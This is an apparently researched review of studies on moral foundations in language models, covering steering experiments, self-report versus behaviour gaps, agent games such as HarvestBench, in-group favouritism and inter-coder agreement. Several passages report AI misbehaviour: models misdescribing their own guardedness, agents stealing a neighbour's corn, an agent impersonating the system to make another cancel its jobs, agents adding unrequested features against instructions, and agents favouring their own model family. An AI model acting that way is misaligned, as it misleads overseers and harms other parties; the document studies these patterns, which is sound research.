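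The individualizing/binding theory predicts that foundations in the same cluster should have more similar directions than foundations in different clusters. Liberty counts as individualizing here. At the same middle layer, the average cosine was 0.265 for pairs in the same cluster and 0.260 for pairs in different clusters, a difference of only 0.005. Reblitz-Richardson calculated this difference for every way of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three, to judge whether it could arise by chance.

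The 20 ways to choose three foundations out of six give only ten divisions, because choosing care, fairness and liberty produces the same two groups as choosing the other three. The p-value is the share of these divisions that do at least as well as the predicted one, including the predicted one itself, so it could not fall below 0.10.

In OLMo-2 1B, the p-values for the predicted division ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, so at least three other divisions always did as well or better. Much of this is because liberty's direction is closer to those of loyalty and authority than to those of care and fairness. When liberty is left out of the published cosines for that middle layer and for the last layer, the predicted division rises to second out of ten. The top division at both layers groups care with sanctity, and fairness with loyalty and authority. Yu and colleagues also found fairness, loyalty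 and authority close together, using different models and sentences, so that grouping is worth testing properly.

Splitting care into physical and emotional harm would make a statistically significant result possible. Seven concerns can be divided into a group of four and a group of three in 35 ways, so the smallest possible p-value would be 1/35, or about 0.03. Alternatively, one could resample the sentences many times and calculate a confidence interval for the difference between 0.265 and 0.260. This method doesn't depend on the number of divisions.

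Probes also detect only what researchers train them to detect. When Reblitz-Richardson had an algorithm group the moral sentences by their hidden states, without giving it the labels, the groups barely matched the foundations. The best result was 0.03 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

### Steering toward loyalty

To test whether their directions affect answers, Yu and colleagues added them to the hidden state while models answered the MFQ-2. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score on the matching scale rose steadily as they added more of the direction and fell when they subtracted it.

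Several problems make that success rate less impressive. For each combination, the researchers searched all the layers and, among those where the score moved smoothly in the right direction, kept the one with the strongest response. They also report no comparison with random directions. The effects could be small, too. For Llama 3.1 8B after post-training, the reported slope implies a rise of about 0.28 points at the strongest setting, where scores run from 1 to 5. The main problem is that they scored only the matching scale, so a direction that made the model choose higher numbers on every item would have passed.

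Steering with the ten closest features usually worked even better than steering with the foundation's direction. This doesn't confirm the features' labels, because the researchers chose features that pointed in nearly the same direction as the foundation's.

In a further test, models steered from authority toward care answered other questionnaires. Their answers about Schwartz's values shifted in the predicted direction in 76 percent of cases. Political self-placement became more liberal in only four of 14 models and more conservative in six. The paper's claim that steering recovers the link between binding values and conservatism therefore does not hold for self-placement, the direct measure of conservatism.

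Andersen and Dichas steered models on the Norwegian MFQ and reported scores for all five foundations, so their experiment can show whether a push toward loyalty affects loyalty alone. They took the hidden states for two Norwegian sentences, one in which the speaker is deeply loyal to family, group and country and will never fail them, and one in which the speaker betrays all three without hesitation. They used the difference between the averages as the loyalty direction and added it at layer 15 with a strength of 5. They built two more directions the same way, one for the individualizing cluster and one for the binding cluster. The table shows Gemma 4's scores, out of 36.

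| Steering | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| Toward loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 |
| Toward betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Toward individualizing values | 28.6 | 32.9 | 30.7 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Toward binding values | 17.1 | 22.9 | 22.1 | 21.5 | 23.2 |

Pushing the model toward loyalty raised its loyalty score by 5.7 points, but also raised authority by more than 8 points and purity by 5.9, and lowered care and fairness by nearly 8 each. On its own, this result could look like a successful push toward binding values in general, since loyalty, authority and purity are also correlated among Norwegians.

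The other rows rule that out. Pushing toward betrayal should have lowered loyalty but raised it by 1.0 point. The individualizing direction raised loyalty by 6.5 points, more than the loyalty direction did, and the binding direction lowered all five scores. The loyalty push mostly flattened the profile, reducing the range of Gemma's scores from 12.6 points to 3.7. The push toward betrayal also flattened it, and brought Gemma closer to the average Norwegian than any other row in the table did.

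Under the loyalty direction, the two larger Qwen models stopped distinguishing between the foundations. Each model's five scores ended up within 0.13 points of one another.

The failure of this one simple method doesn't prove that selective steering is impossible. A direction based on a single pair of sentences will also include every other difference between them, such as emotional tone. Andersen and Dichas also used the same layer for every model and chose the strength on a model that had failed their attention check. The larger study averaged over hundreds of vignettes, selected a layer for each foundation and adjusted the strength to each model. Repeating that study and reporting all the scales would show whether those improvements produce a selective effect.

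Describing a character in the prompt worked much better. Andersen and Dichas told the models to answer as someone who valued either individual welfare or loyalty and tradition. Switching between these characters changed the two cluster scores by a combined 20 to 33 points in the three models that passed the attention check.

### Knowing about a value and having one

A model has to represent both sets of values to play both of those characters, or to follow a novel about a traitor. Finding a loyalty direction therefore shows that a model can tell loyalty from other subjects, which it could do without valuing loyalty. The directions found in base models support this, because a base model continues text written from any moral outlook.

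Successful steering also shows that the direction can influence answers. But it may do so by changing how the model portrays a loyal person or which words it chooses. For example, Liga and colleagues built a direction from the difference between moral phrases and phrases about other standards, such as etiquette. Adding it made all 14 models more likely to call a matter moral when asked what kind of matter it was. When the researchers asked for a verdict instead, the same direction lowered the models' evaluations of every kind of phrase, so making a model treat something as a moral issue does not necessarily make it care more about the moral side.

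They also found that the models' knowledge of which standard applies contributes little to their verdicts. When asked, the models picked the same standard as human annotators for 81 to 92 percent of prompts. But removing the direction for moral words at one layer in eight of the smaller models weakened the preference for the morally better act by only 2 to 11 percent, though it affected moral verdicts more than others in seven of the eight. Removing the ten influential attention heads had a bigger effect, but it weakened judgments about etiquette and prudence as much as moral ones. Models may hold the information in several places, so removing it from one layer may underestimate its importance. Still, these models seem to use largely the same components to judge moral violations and breaches of etiquette.

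Evidence that an agent has a loyalty value would have to come from its decisions. If it has one, the loyalty direction should become active when the agent faces a choice involving its group, even if nobody mentions loyalty. Removing the direction should make the agent more likely to betray the group. It should also affect that choice more than it affects unrelated choices, and more than removing a random direction does. None of these studies tested this, since they all used questionnaires, short phrases or labelled text.

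The same tools could help explain the loyalty puzzle. Researchers could measure activity along a well-tested loyalty direction while a model rates the vignettes. If the activity is weak, the model may not be detecting the disloyalty. If the activity is strong and the rating is still low, the model detects the disloyalty but gives it little weight. In the second case, frequent loyalty language in the model's own writing would not contradict its lenient ratings, because a model can write about a value that has little effect on its verdicts.

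## Comparing what models say with what agents do

Questionnaires, vignettes and steering experiments all end with a model giving an answer, and the model loses nothing by giving it. A loyal person stays with the group even when leaving would benefit them more. Behavioural tests give agents choices of that kind.

### Turning a foundation into a test

A good behavioural test has a choice with a cost, a control condition, and a prediction made from the questionnaire score.

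Points and fuel are of no use to an agent outside the task, but it still behaves differently when a choice means giving them up. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, sorted agents into groups with arbitrary names and asked each one to divide ten points between a member of its own group and a member of another. When GPT-4.1-mini could not keep any points, seeing the group names led it to give its own side 6.2 points more than the other. When it could keep some, the difference was 1.8 points.

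Part of that drop is arithmetic, because agents that had not yet played together kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, depending on the model, and so had less to divide unequally. In one variant, agents kept about four points and gave their own group about 2.6 more than the other, so their own group still received roughly 70 percent of what they gave away. However, more than half of the answers in the free version gave one side all ten points, and those splits disappeared. A study should report separately how much agents give away and how unevenly they divide it.

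An agent that steers around a pig may do so to protect the pig, or because it steers around everything. The control condition separates these explanations by replacing the pig with an object such as a hay bale. If the agent gives up just as much to avoid the hay bale, its caution has little to do with protecting the pig. The useful measure is the difference between the rates at which it avoids the pig and the hay bale.

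The prediction, made in advance, might be that agents with higher care scores will pay to spare the pig more often than the bale, and that loyalty scores will predict this less well. A single agent that scores high on care and spares pigs is almost no evidence that the two are linked, because nearly all agents might do both. All the experiments below lack at least one of these elements, most often the prediction.

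### The donation experiment

Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) made the first broad use of the MFQ on general-purpose language models in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-3 and PaLM each question 50 times and took the most common answer. Fraser and colleagues had already given the MFQ to Delphi, a model trained specifically for moral judgment.

They then tested whether moral prompts changed the behaviour of DaVinci2, a version of GPT-3. For each foundation, they tried several prompts and kept the one that most raised its score relative to the others. With one of these prompts in place, the model had a conversation about donating to Save the Children. If it was willing to give, it chose one of five amounts between $10 and $250. They ran 20 conversations per prompt and averaged the amounts. The model gave 39 percent less when the prompt prioritized the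 care/harm foundation than when it prioritized loyalty.

The difference is large, but its direction is surprising. If the prompt had strengthened care, the model should have given more to a children's charity. The average is also imprecise, since changing the donation in a single conversation from $250 to $10 would lower it by $12.

A bigger problem is that the same prompt influenced both the questionnaire score and the donation. A model told to put loyalty first will answer the loyalty items accordingly, and may then play a generous group member when asked to donate. It is following an instruction both times, and it has no money to lose. The experiment is good evidence that a moral instruction can affect a task it doesn't mention, which matters to anyone configuring an agent, but it is not evidence of what the model values without the instruction.

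To study that, researchers could configure many agents without mentioning morality and test whether their care scores predict their donations. They could also use a prompt that emphasizes a trait unrelated to morality, such as punctuality, to see how much any change of character affects donations.

### Self-reports and behaviour across 25 models

When a questionnaire designed for people fails to predict what a model does, this may be because human categories don't fit models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 new items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times. Their answers formed five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

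Contreras also collected 2,500 replies from these models to ordinary user prompts. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies on the same five traits, and three language models rated all of them. The two sets of ratings agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings (95 percent interval −0.07 to 0.18).

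Guardedness is the clearest case of models' self-reports failing to match people's ratings. People's ratings were more reliable for this trait than for any other, but their correlation with the self-reports was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly above average. Verbosity had the closest match, with a correlation of 0.40.

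The self-reports were inaccurate even though the questionnaire had excellent internal consistency, with alphas of at least 0.93, and Contreras had written about half the items to be reverse-keyed.

With 25 models, the intervals for individual traits are wide, so a moderate correlation for one trait is still possible. The replies were short answers to users rather than the actions of agents working through a task. None of the five traits is a moral foundation, although Jung and colleagues also found weak results for the MFQ and moral advice.

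The choice of rater also matters. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. Using only language models as judges would have made the self-reports look valid.

In the TU Delft bachelor's thesis *Evaluating the Value-Action Gap in Small Language Models using Moral Foundations Theory*, Lekkerkerker (2026) tested whether giving a model a moral persona brings its statements and choices closer together. Lekkerkerker asked three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters whether they agreed with a value, such as equality, in a particular social context, then had them choose among six actions ranging from strongly in line with the value to strongly against it.

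Without a persona, the stated view contradicted the chosen action in 62 of 616 scenarios for Gemma 2, 199 for Llama 3.2 and 480 for Qwen 2.5. In 477 of Qwen's 480 contradictions, the stated view rejected the value and the chosen action supported it. Because Qwen's contradictions almost all run in the same direction, they look more like a response bias than hypocrisy.

Lekkerkerker then tested personas with all 64 combinations of high and low settings for six moral foundations. Contradictions became less common with 45 of the personas for Qwen, but with only 16 for Gemma and 13 for Llama. The "actions" were multiple-choice answers with no consequences, so the thesis compares two kinds of statement. Lekkerkerker also scored the answers against Schwartz's values, so the results can't show whether a high-care persona acts more caringly.

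### Paying to spare an animal

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models will use extra fuel to avoid harming animals. Nine models each drove two tractors to bring in a corn harvest. When an animal was in the way, the tractor stopped and the model chose whether to drive over it with no fuel penalty, go around it, usually for 2 units of fuel, or leave the pasture, which took more. Driving over a hay bale also had no penalty, while hitting a rock had a penalty of 10 units. Every model avoided at least about 99 percent of the rocks, so the models that killed animals evidently understood their options.

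According to the instructions, the drivers' team would be scored on deliveries, teamwork and "your morality", which was not defined. A second version of the instructions omitted morality. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Animals driven over | Hay bales driven over | Difference in points | Animals driven over, morality omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 70% | 70 | 100% |
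| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 1% | 0 | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 92% | 90 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 61 | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 100% | 11 | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 99% | 0 | 98.8% |

Sol, unlike Terra, spared hay bales as often as animals, and its messages to the other driver explained that it didn't want to damage the bales. Counting only dead animals misses this difference and makes the two look equally caring.

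The last column suggests that these agents gave weight to animals' welfare mainly when their instructions mentioned morality. The donation experiment had a similar problem, but here the instruction never mentioned animals, so the models had to infer that acting morally includes sparing a pig. Their reasoning often started from the scoring criterion and then moved to the animal, so they may have been trying to score well.

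Other parts of the set-up also changed the kill rate. Removing four sentences about how the tractor works, none of which mentioned animals, lowered the rate from 18 to about 3 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 39 to about 4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Switching off reasoning raised Claude Haiku 4.5's rate from 4.5 to 94.3 percent. The result of a care test therefore applies to the agent as configured, and the agent's owner can change that result by accident.

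When going around an animal took 8 units of fuel instead of 1, Sonnet 5's kill rate rose from 17 to 39 percent, while Terra still spared about 95 percent of the animals. But the sacrifice was small, since no tractor ever ran out of fuel and Terra harvested more of its own field than any other model.

All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the models were partly protecting the farm's property. If so, some of their apparent care for the animals was for the owner's benefit.

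Behavioural tests of care can also give conflicting results. Four of the models had taken an earlier test of whether a model acting as a travel agent considers animal welfare when booking trips. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the four on that test and worst on HarvestBench. In the travel test, the model had to notice a harm that nobody had pointed out, whereas HarvestBench shows it the animal and the price. A care score might predict one kind of behaviour and not the other.

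In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) found that how kindly agents speak to other AI agents can also differ from how willing they are to give something up to help them. By welfare regard they mean caring about how others fare for those others' own sake, not because they are useful. They measured behaviour consistent with it in five models across seven settings. In one setting, an agent could comfort a subordinate agent after a hostile code review. In another, it could give up its places in a queue for computing time so that a second agent could work.

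Claude Opus 4.8 comforted the subordinate most often and Grok 4.3 almost never did, yet Grok was the most willing to give up its places in the queue. The reversal is modest, since the models differed by only 17 percentage points on the queue. Still, coding only the agents' messages for care would rank these two models in the opposite order from their behavior in the queue.

### Taking sides

The same study tested whether agents favour other agents from their own model family. Two of the five models, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did, while Grok treated its own family worse. Averaged over all seven settings, the differences were at most 13 percentage points. Opus showed the bias in five settings, though the result did not replicate in one of those five. Gemini's bias came mainly from two settings.

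Cassel and colleagues then swapped the models' names. When GPT-5.5 appeared as Opus 4.8, Opus shared resources with it 51 percent of the time. When another copy of Opus appeared as GPT-5.5, Opus shared with it only 15 percent of the time. Only the label had a clear effect. Opus rated the two models as about equally capable, so a belief that its own family does better work is unlikely to explain the difference.

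*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the worry that agents will treat all AI systems as "us" and people as "them". The researchers placed 64 agents in two groups and had them divide points between two recipients. When both groups consisted of agents, they favoured their own. When the instructions said the other group was entirely human, the favouritism disappeared. The researchers think models have learned a norm of treating people well, and report that the bias can return when an agent is unsure whether its counterpart is human. The agents dividing the points received none themselves, so they gave up nothing by favouring their own group, and this kind of choice tends to exaggerate favouritism.

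*Truth or Tribe* (2026) instead defines the groups by how similar the agents' personas are. That makes favouritism harder to interpret, since an agent may side with a similar peer simply because their views are similar.

Chen's experiments give the fullest explanation of why agents take sides. Eight agents in two groups divided points over ten rounds, and each then made further choices in which it could keep points for itself. On 11 of 15 OpenAI models, this shared history increased favouritism by about 3.5 to 8 points, far more than the group names alone did. Part of the increase arose because agents with a history kept fewer points and so had more to give.

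When Chen replaced the real history with a scripted one, the direction of the favouritism changed. Agents that had seen everyone share equally showed little or no favouritism. On all 15 models, agents that had seen their own group favour the other group also favoured the other group. Chen concludes that agents conform to the behaviour they observe and have no fixed preference for their own group. Claude Opus 5.5 is a partial exception, because it copied generosity toward the other group but hardly copied favouritism toward its own.

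### Why favouring one's own kind is not yet loyalty

An agent that gives more to agents that share its name might be loyal, or it might trust agents that resemble it, prefer its developer's products, or copy behavior it has seen. Loyalty, as moral foundations theory uses the term, should also keep an agent in its group when leaving is attractive and make it harsher on traitors than on outsiders.

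Some of Chen's other experiments come closer to loyalty in this sense. Agents in groups of unequal wealth were offered the chance to move to another group for free. Eight of the 15 models never accepted, and six more accepted at most 10 percent of the time. Agents in the poorest group mostly explained that they stayed because fellow members had returned their favours. The theory assigns that reason to fairness, although staying looks like loyalty.

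Agents' answers, however, overstated their loyalty when their group was under attack. Chen scripted five rounds in which a rival group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group, while a neutral third group was available. When asked, none of the agents running on GPT-4.1 or GPT-6 Astra said they would leave. When Chen let them leave by giving up 3 of their 10 points, all of them did.

The evidence on traitors is also mixed. On 14 of the 15 models, nearly all agents gave up a point to disavow a group member caught cheating in a tournament. But cheating breaks the rules without betraying the group, and several models were more lenient toward a cheater from their own group than toward one from outside it. Members who deserted to another group were closer to traitors, but nobody punished them.

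A better test would have a member of the agent's group pass its plans to a rival and, in a matched version, have an outsider steal the same plans. The agent could pay to punish whoever did it. If loyalty guides the agent, it should pay more to punish the insider. The same agents should also rate vignettes about similar acts, to show whether models that rate betrayal leniently also punish it less.

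### Authority, fairness and sanctity

The authority foundation concerns respect for rank and the duties that superiors and subordinates owe each other. Following instructions isn't evidence that an agent scores high on it, because developers train models to do what a prompt asks, and doing so doesn't require believing that a soldier should obey a captain. Contreras's deference factor can't stand in for a measure of authority, since it mainly covers staying within the request and withholding judgment. The correlation between models' self-reported deference and people's ratings of it was −0.10.

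Disobedience is equally ambiguous. When Cassel and colleagues asked models to build experiments that might distress other models, some added an unrequested way for the subject to leave. These models may have put care above authority, or assumed that the researcher would approve.

Other episodes suggest that agents do consider who is giving an order. In the queue experiment, one agent posed as the system and told another to cancel its jobs. Agents that received such messages generally recognized the trick and refused, perhaps out of ordinary caution about fraud. A test of authority would have a supervisor, a peer and a subordinate each give the agent the same order, one that goes against its interests, and would also record how the agent treats a third party who defies the supervisor.

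Fairness is easier to test, but an even split can be misleading. GPT-6 Astra divided the points equally in 590 of 592 answers after real play. After a scripted history in which each group favoured itself, it gave its own side 5.6 points more. Its equal splits after real play therefore probably reflected the equal splits it had seen there, a pattern it had started itself. An even split also doesn't distinguish equality from proportionality unless the recipients have contributed different amounts.

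HarvestBench tests for theft, which is also relevant to fairness. All nine models took corn from the neighbour's field, and the line about morality made no significant difference. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the line affected how the models treated animals because the game paused with a prompt about each one, whereas nothing drew attention to the theft.

Sanctity is the hardest foundation to test, and none of these experiments measures it. A test needs a degrading but harmless act that would help the agent finish its task. For example, an agent cleaning a simulated building might save time by using an altar cloth as a rag, with an ordinary tablecloth of equal value as the control. The scenario must be one in which nobody could know or mind, because otherwise an agent that spared the cloth might be protecting someone's feelings. Scenarios about sex or bodily disgust are even harder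 to interpret. Developers train models to avoid lurid content, so a refusal could come from that training or from anything resembling a concern for purity, and the test couldn't distinguish them.

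## Coding moral content by hand and how far people agree

Researchers also label the moral concerns expressed in the many messages, plans and explanations that language-model agents write. Software now does most of this labelling, but researchers build and test it using labels supplied by people. If people can't agree on which texts express loyalty, for example, researchers can't show that the software identifies it correctly.

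### What a coder has to decide

An agent might write to a teammate, "We agreed to keep this plan inside the team, so I won't send it to the other group." A coder first has to decide whether this is a moral statement or a note about procedure. If it is moral, it could express loyalty to the team, fairness (keeping an agreement) or authority (if the team's leader made the rule). The coder may also have to record whether the message upholds or violates the foundation.

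*Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, 2020) presents a collection of labelled tweets with a full coding guide. Coders decide whether a tweet has moral content, choose the foundation it seems most associated with, and then add any others that apply. Each foundation has a virtue label and a vice label, such as loyalty and betrayal, and "nonmoral" brings the total to 11 labels.

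Many later studies combine each foundation's virtue and vice into one label. This matters for the loyalty puzzle because the loyalty vignettes cover only disloyal acts, while a combined loyalty label also covers praise for teamwork. A model could judge betrayal leniently and still often praise teamwork.

Hoover and colleagues sometimes asked coders to name the dominant foundation in a text. Coders agreed on this far less than on whether a given foundation was present, so the guide recommends a separate yes-or-no decision for each foundation. *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024) reports the same problem, but this may not be independent evidence because its coding guide closely follows the Twitter guide.

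Coders also need to know whose view they are coding. Hoover and colleagues give the example "Everything that is going on with abortion these days is reprehensible." A secular liberal who writes this is probably concerned with women's rights, and therefore fairness, while a conservative Christian may be concerned with purity. Hoover and colleagues train coders to rely mainly on the text and to infer the writer's intention only when there are strong grounds for it. But coders can't be completely literal, because someone who wants to "MURDER" a dog for being too cute is not expressing a wish to harm it.

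Quotation also makes coding difficult, because an agent that reports being called a traitor uses the language of betrayal but may reject the accusation. *Extracting Latent Moral Information from Text Narratives* (Weber, Mangus and colleagues, 2018) describes Clifford and Jerit's study of news articles, in which coders recorded whether the article endorsed or rejected the context of each moral word. Other studies ask coders which of their own moral intuitions a text triggers. The answers describe the coders' reactions, and a coder may feel disgust that the writer did not.

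The examples in a coding guide influence what coders count as each foundation. For loyalty, Hoover and colleagues list "solidarity", "nation", "family" and "support". A coder who follows that list might label an agent's offer to support a colleague as loyalty, although no rival group is involved and the offer is arguably closer to care.

### Three collections of labelled text

Most automatic coders are trained or tested on one or more of three collections. The table gives their sizes as reported by Skorski and Landowska (2025) in *Beyond Human Judgment*.

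| Collection | Texts | Annotations | Coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus | 33,686 tweets on seven topics | 128,454 | 23, trained |
| Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus | 17,885 comments from 12 forums | 61,226 | 6, trained |
| News passages behind the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary | 54,867 segments | 73,001 | 654, recruited online |

The original paper on the Twitter corpus describes a slightly different version, with 35,108 tweets and 13 coders. The topics include Black Lives Matter, the 2016 US presidential election and Hurricane Sandy. Moral language is rare even on such topics, so for each one Hoover and colleagues took the 500 tweets that most resembled a set of seed words for each virtue and vice, then added 500 with little resemblance to any. Because the sample was not random, the share of loyalty tweets in the corpus does not measure how common loyalty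 is on Twitter.

The 13 coders were undergraduates at the University of Southern California. Ten described themselves as liberal, one as moderate and two as conservative. They averaged 3.67 for care and 1.86 for loyalty on the MFQ's 0–5 scale.

The news collection came from a simpler task. Weber and colleagues assigned each coder a foundation and asked them to highlight the parts of an article that related to it. They recruited 854 people, and 557 finished. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) also gives 854 coders for the same 73,001 highlights, so the figure of 654 may be a misprint. Segments average only 1.3 annotations, compared with 3.8 per tweet and 3.4 per Reddit comment.

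Researchers then have to turn several people's labels into one. Hoover and colleagues gave a tweet a label if at least half of its coders had chosen it, so two out of four was enough. For the election tweets, 61 percent of the labels from an even number of coders had been chosen by exactly half of them. The Mformer researchers, who trained a classifier on the kinds of text in all three collections, counted a news sentence as loyalty if at least one coder had highlighted any part of it for loyalty.

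### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement, the share of texts on which two coders make the same decision, is misleading when a label is rare. Suppose two coders read the same 1,000 posts and each marks 50 as loyalty, but only 25 posts are marked by both. Their raw agreement is still 95%, because they also agree on the 925 posts that neither marked.

| | B marks loyalty | B does not | Total |
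|---|---|---|---|
| A marks loyalty | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| A does not | 25 | 925 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The two coders agree on 25 + 925 = 950 of the 1,000 posts, or 95 percent. But they would also agree on most posts if each had marked 50 at random. The chance that both mark a given post would be 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the chance that neither does would be 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so chance agreement is 90.5 percent.

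Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the coders achieved:

κ = (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.045 / 0.095 ≈ 0.47

This kappa describes the coders' agreement better than the 95 percent figure does, because they agreed on only a third of the 75 posts that either of them marked. If each had marked 500 posts and they had still agreed on 95 percent of all posts, chance agreement would be 50 percent and kappa would be 0.90.

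Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is 0.05. To get the expected figure, alpha pools the two coders' labels, of which 100 out of 2,000 are loyalty, and calculates how often two labels drawn from the pool would differ. That is about 0.095, so alpha is also about 0.47. (This is a different statistic from Cronbach's alpha.)

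Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of coders and with missing labels, which is why *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of moral judgments about "canceling", used it. But alpha can't measure agreement between coders who labelled none of the same texts. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) maps which of the 23 Twitter coders labelled the same tweets and finds groups with no tweets in common, so the level of agreement between those groups is unknown.

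Some researchers consider kappa too harsh on rare labels and report a prevalence- and bias-adjusted version, PABAK. For a yes-or-no label, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so the two coders above would score 0.90. But if each had marked 50 posts with none in common, they would still have agreed on 90 percent of posts, giving a PABAK of 0.80 and a kappa of −0.05. A high PABAK for a rare foundation therefore mainly shows that coders agree on where it is absent.

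### How well coders agree on each foundation

The table compares kappa and PABAK. The kappas are averages over six of the seven Twitter topics, calculated from Hoover and colleagues' published figures, with separate values for virtue and vice. The averages leave out Hurricane Sandy because its published figures are identical to those for the whole corpus, so one set must be a mistake. The PABAK values come from Skorski and Landowska, who merged virtue and vice.

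| Foundation | Kappa, Twitter (virtue / vice) | PABAK, Twitter | PABAK, Reddit | PABAK, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.28 / 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Fairness | 0.30 / 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Loyalty | 0.31 / 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Authority | 0.19 / 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Sanctity | 0.21 / 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.44 |

The kappas are low for every foundation, and lower for betrayal than for loyalty. They also vary widely by topic. For loyalty, kappa was 0.64 for tweets about Black Lives Matter and 0.11 for tweets collected for research on hate speech. PABAK for the hate-speech tweets was 0.90, because hardly any of them expressed loyalty.

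Coders don't agree much better on whether a text is moral at all. PABAK for any moral content was 0.34 on Twitter and 0.38 on Reddit, so two coders gave the same answer about two-thirds of the time. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) covers moralizing language in several kinds of text. Its coders agreed on 57 percent of the passages without moralizing and only 22 percent of those with it.

### What training changed, and what highlighting changed

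In the first four of six studies, Weber and colleagues tested whether better training improves agreement between coders. Students read political news articles and chose the most prominent moral foundation in each, then the second most prominent. All the students completed about an hour of online training and had to pass comprehension checks. Some also attended weekly meetings, and the most highly trained took a seminar on the theory, with about two and a half hours a week of coding practice and discussion.

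| Training | Average alpha, main foundation | Average alpha, match on either foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Online only | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Online and weekly meetings | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Online, meetings and seminar | 0.14 | 0.18 |

Researchers usually want an agreement score of at least 0.80. In one pair of highly trained coders, one chose loyalty as the main foundation for 9 articles and the other for 18, and they agreed on 5. Coding the people and organizations in an article worked no better than coding the whole article, with average kappas from 0.09 to 0.21. Weber and colleagues had thought it might work better because journalists tend to avoid moralizing themselves.

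These results show that a seminar adds little to an hour of instruction, at least for this task. Every group had some training, so the results don't show that training is useless. The task was also unusually hard, because coders had to pick the dominant foundation of a whole news article. Hoover and colleagues, too, found coders' choice of a dominant foundation unreliable.

Earlier studies mostly reported agreement coefficients above 0.70. Weber and colleagues suspect that many were too high because coders had discussed cases with each other or were members of the research team. In one study with a kappa of 0.85, both coders had co-written the paper. Hoover and colleagues also let their coders discuss disagreements and change labels in the early stages, but warned against "fabricating agreement".

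For the last two studies, Weber and colleagues had coders highlight passages instead. They assigned each coder a foundation, gave a short training that included a seven-minute video, and told coders not to highlight when in doubt. The coders were 227 students in the fifth study and the online crowd that produced the news collection in the sixth. To measure agreement, the researchers compared the words in each highlight with those in other highlights of the same article. They checked, for example, whether loyalty highlights were on average most similar to other loyalty highlights. They also simulated coders who highlighted passages at random.

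People did better than the simulated coders for all five foundations in both studies, but the improvement was small. Weber and colleagues call this agreement acceptable and recommend large crowds with light training over small groups of experts. Among loyalty highlights, 28 percent in the student study and 22 percent in the crowd study were most similar to other loyalty highlights, compared with about 20 percent expected by chance with five foundations. The student study also used 20 articles on which earlier coders had agreed relatively well.

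Beating random highlighting is a much lower standard than an alpha of 0.80, and the two measures can't be compared directly. Skorski and Landowska calculated PABAK for three collections and got the lowest values for the news collection. The case for highlighting is therefore mostly practical. It is quick enough for many people to code the same text, so researchers can average out differences between individual coders, but the news collection has too few highlights per segment to benefit much.

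### Is disagreement error or a difference in moral perception?

Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, treat disagreement mainly as noise. They score how divided the coders were on each text and how well each label fits its text, then remove the labels that look noisiest. Classifiers trained on the remaining labels did better on three widely used datasets. This improvement does not prove that the removed labels were wrong, because clear cases are easier to learn whatever the reason coders disagreed about the others.

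Weber, Hopp and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, arguing that if people differ in how strongly they feel each moral concern, they should also differ in what they see in a text, so there may be no single correct label. As evidence, they report that pairs of coders with similar political and social attitudes agreed more often.

That evidence is weak. All the predictors together explained only 5.6 percent of the variation in agreement between pairs. The strongest predictor was the variety of words in the articles, which suggests that some texts were simply harder to read. Similar MFQ scores predicted agreement only for fairness, but if the argument were right, they should predict it for every foundation.

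*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) sensibly attributes some disagreement to overlapping categories or poor task design, which better guidelines can reduce. Other disagreement reflects who the coders are and will remain. Many texts involve both kinds, so the two can't be cleanly separated. The abortion example shows another cause, because two coders with identical values could still guess differently about an unknown writer.

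The choice between these views determines what a gold standard, the set of labels researchers use to judge an automatic coder, should contain. If disagreement is error, the aim is to recover one true label for each text, most simply by majority vote. Skorski and Landowska use a statistical model that estimates the true label together with each coder's reliability, so that a reliable coder's label counts for more.

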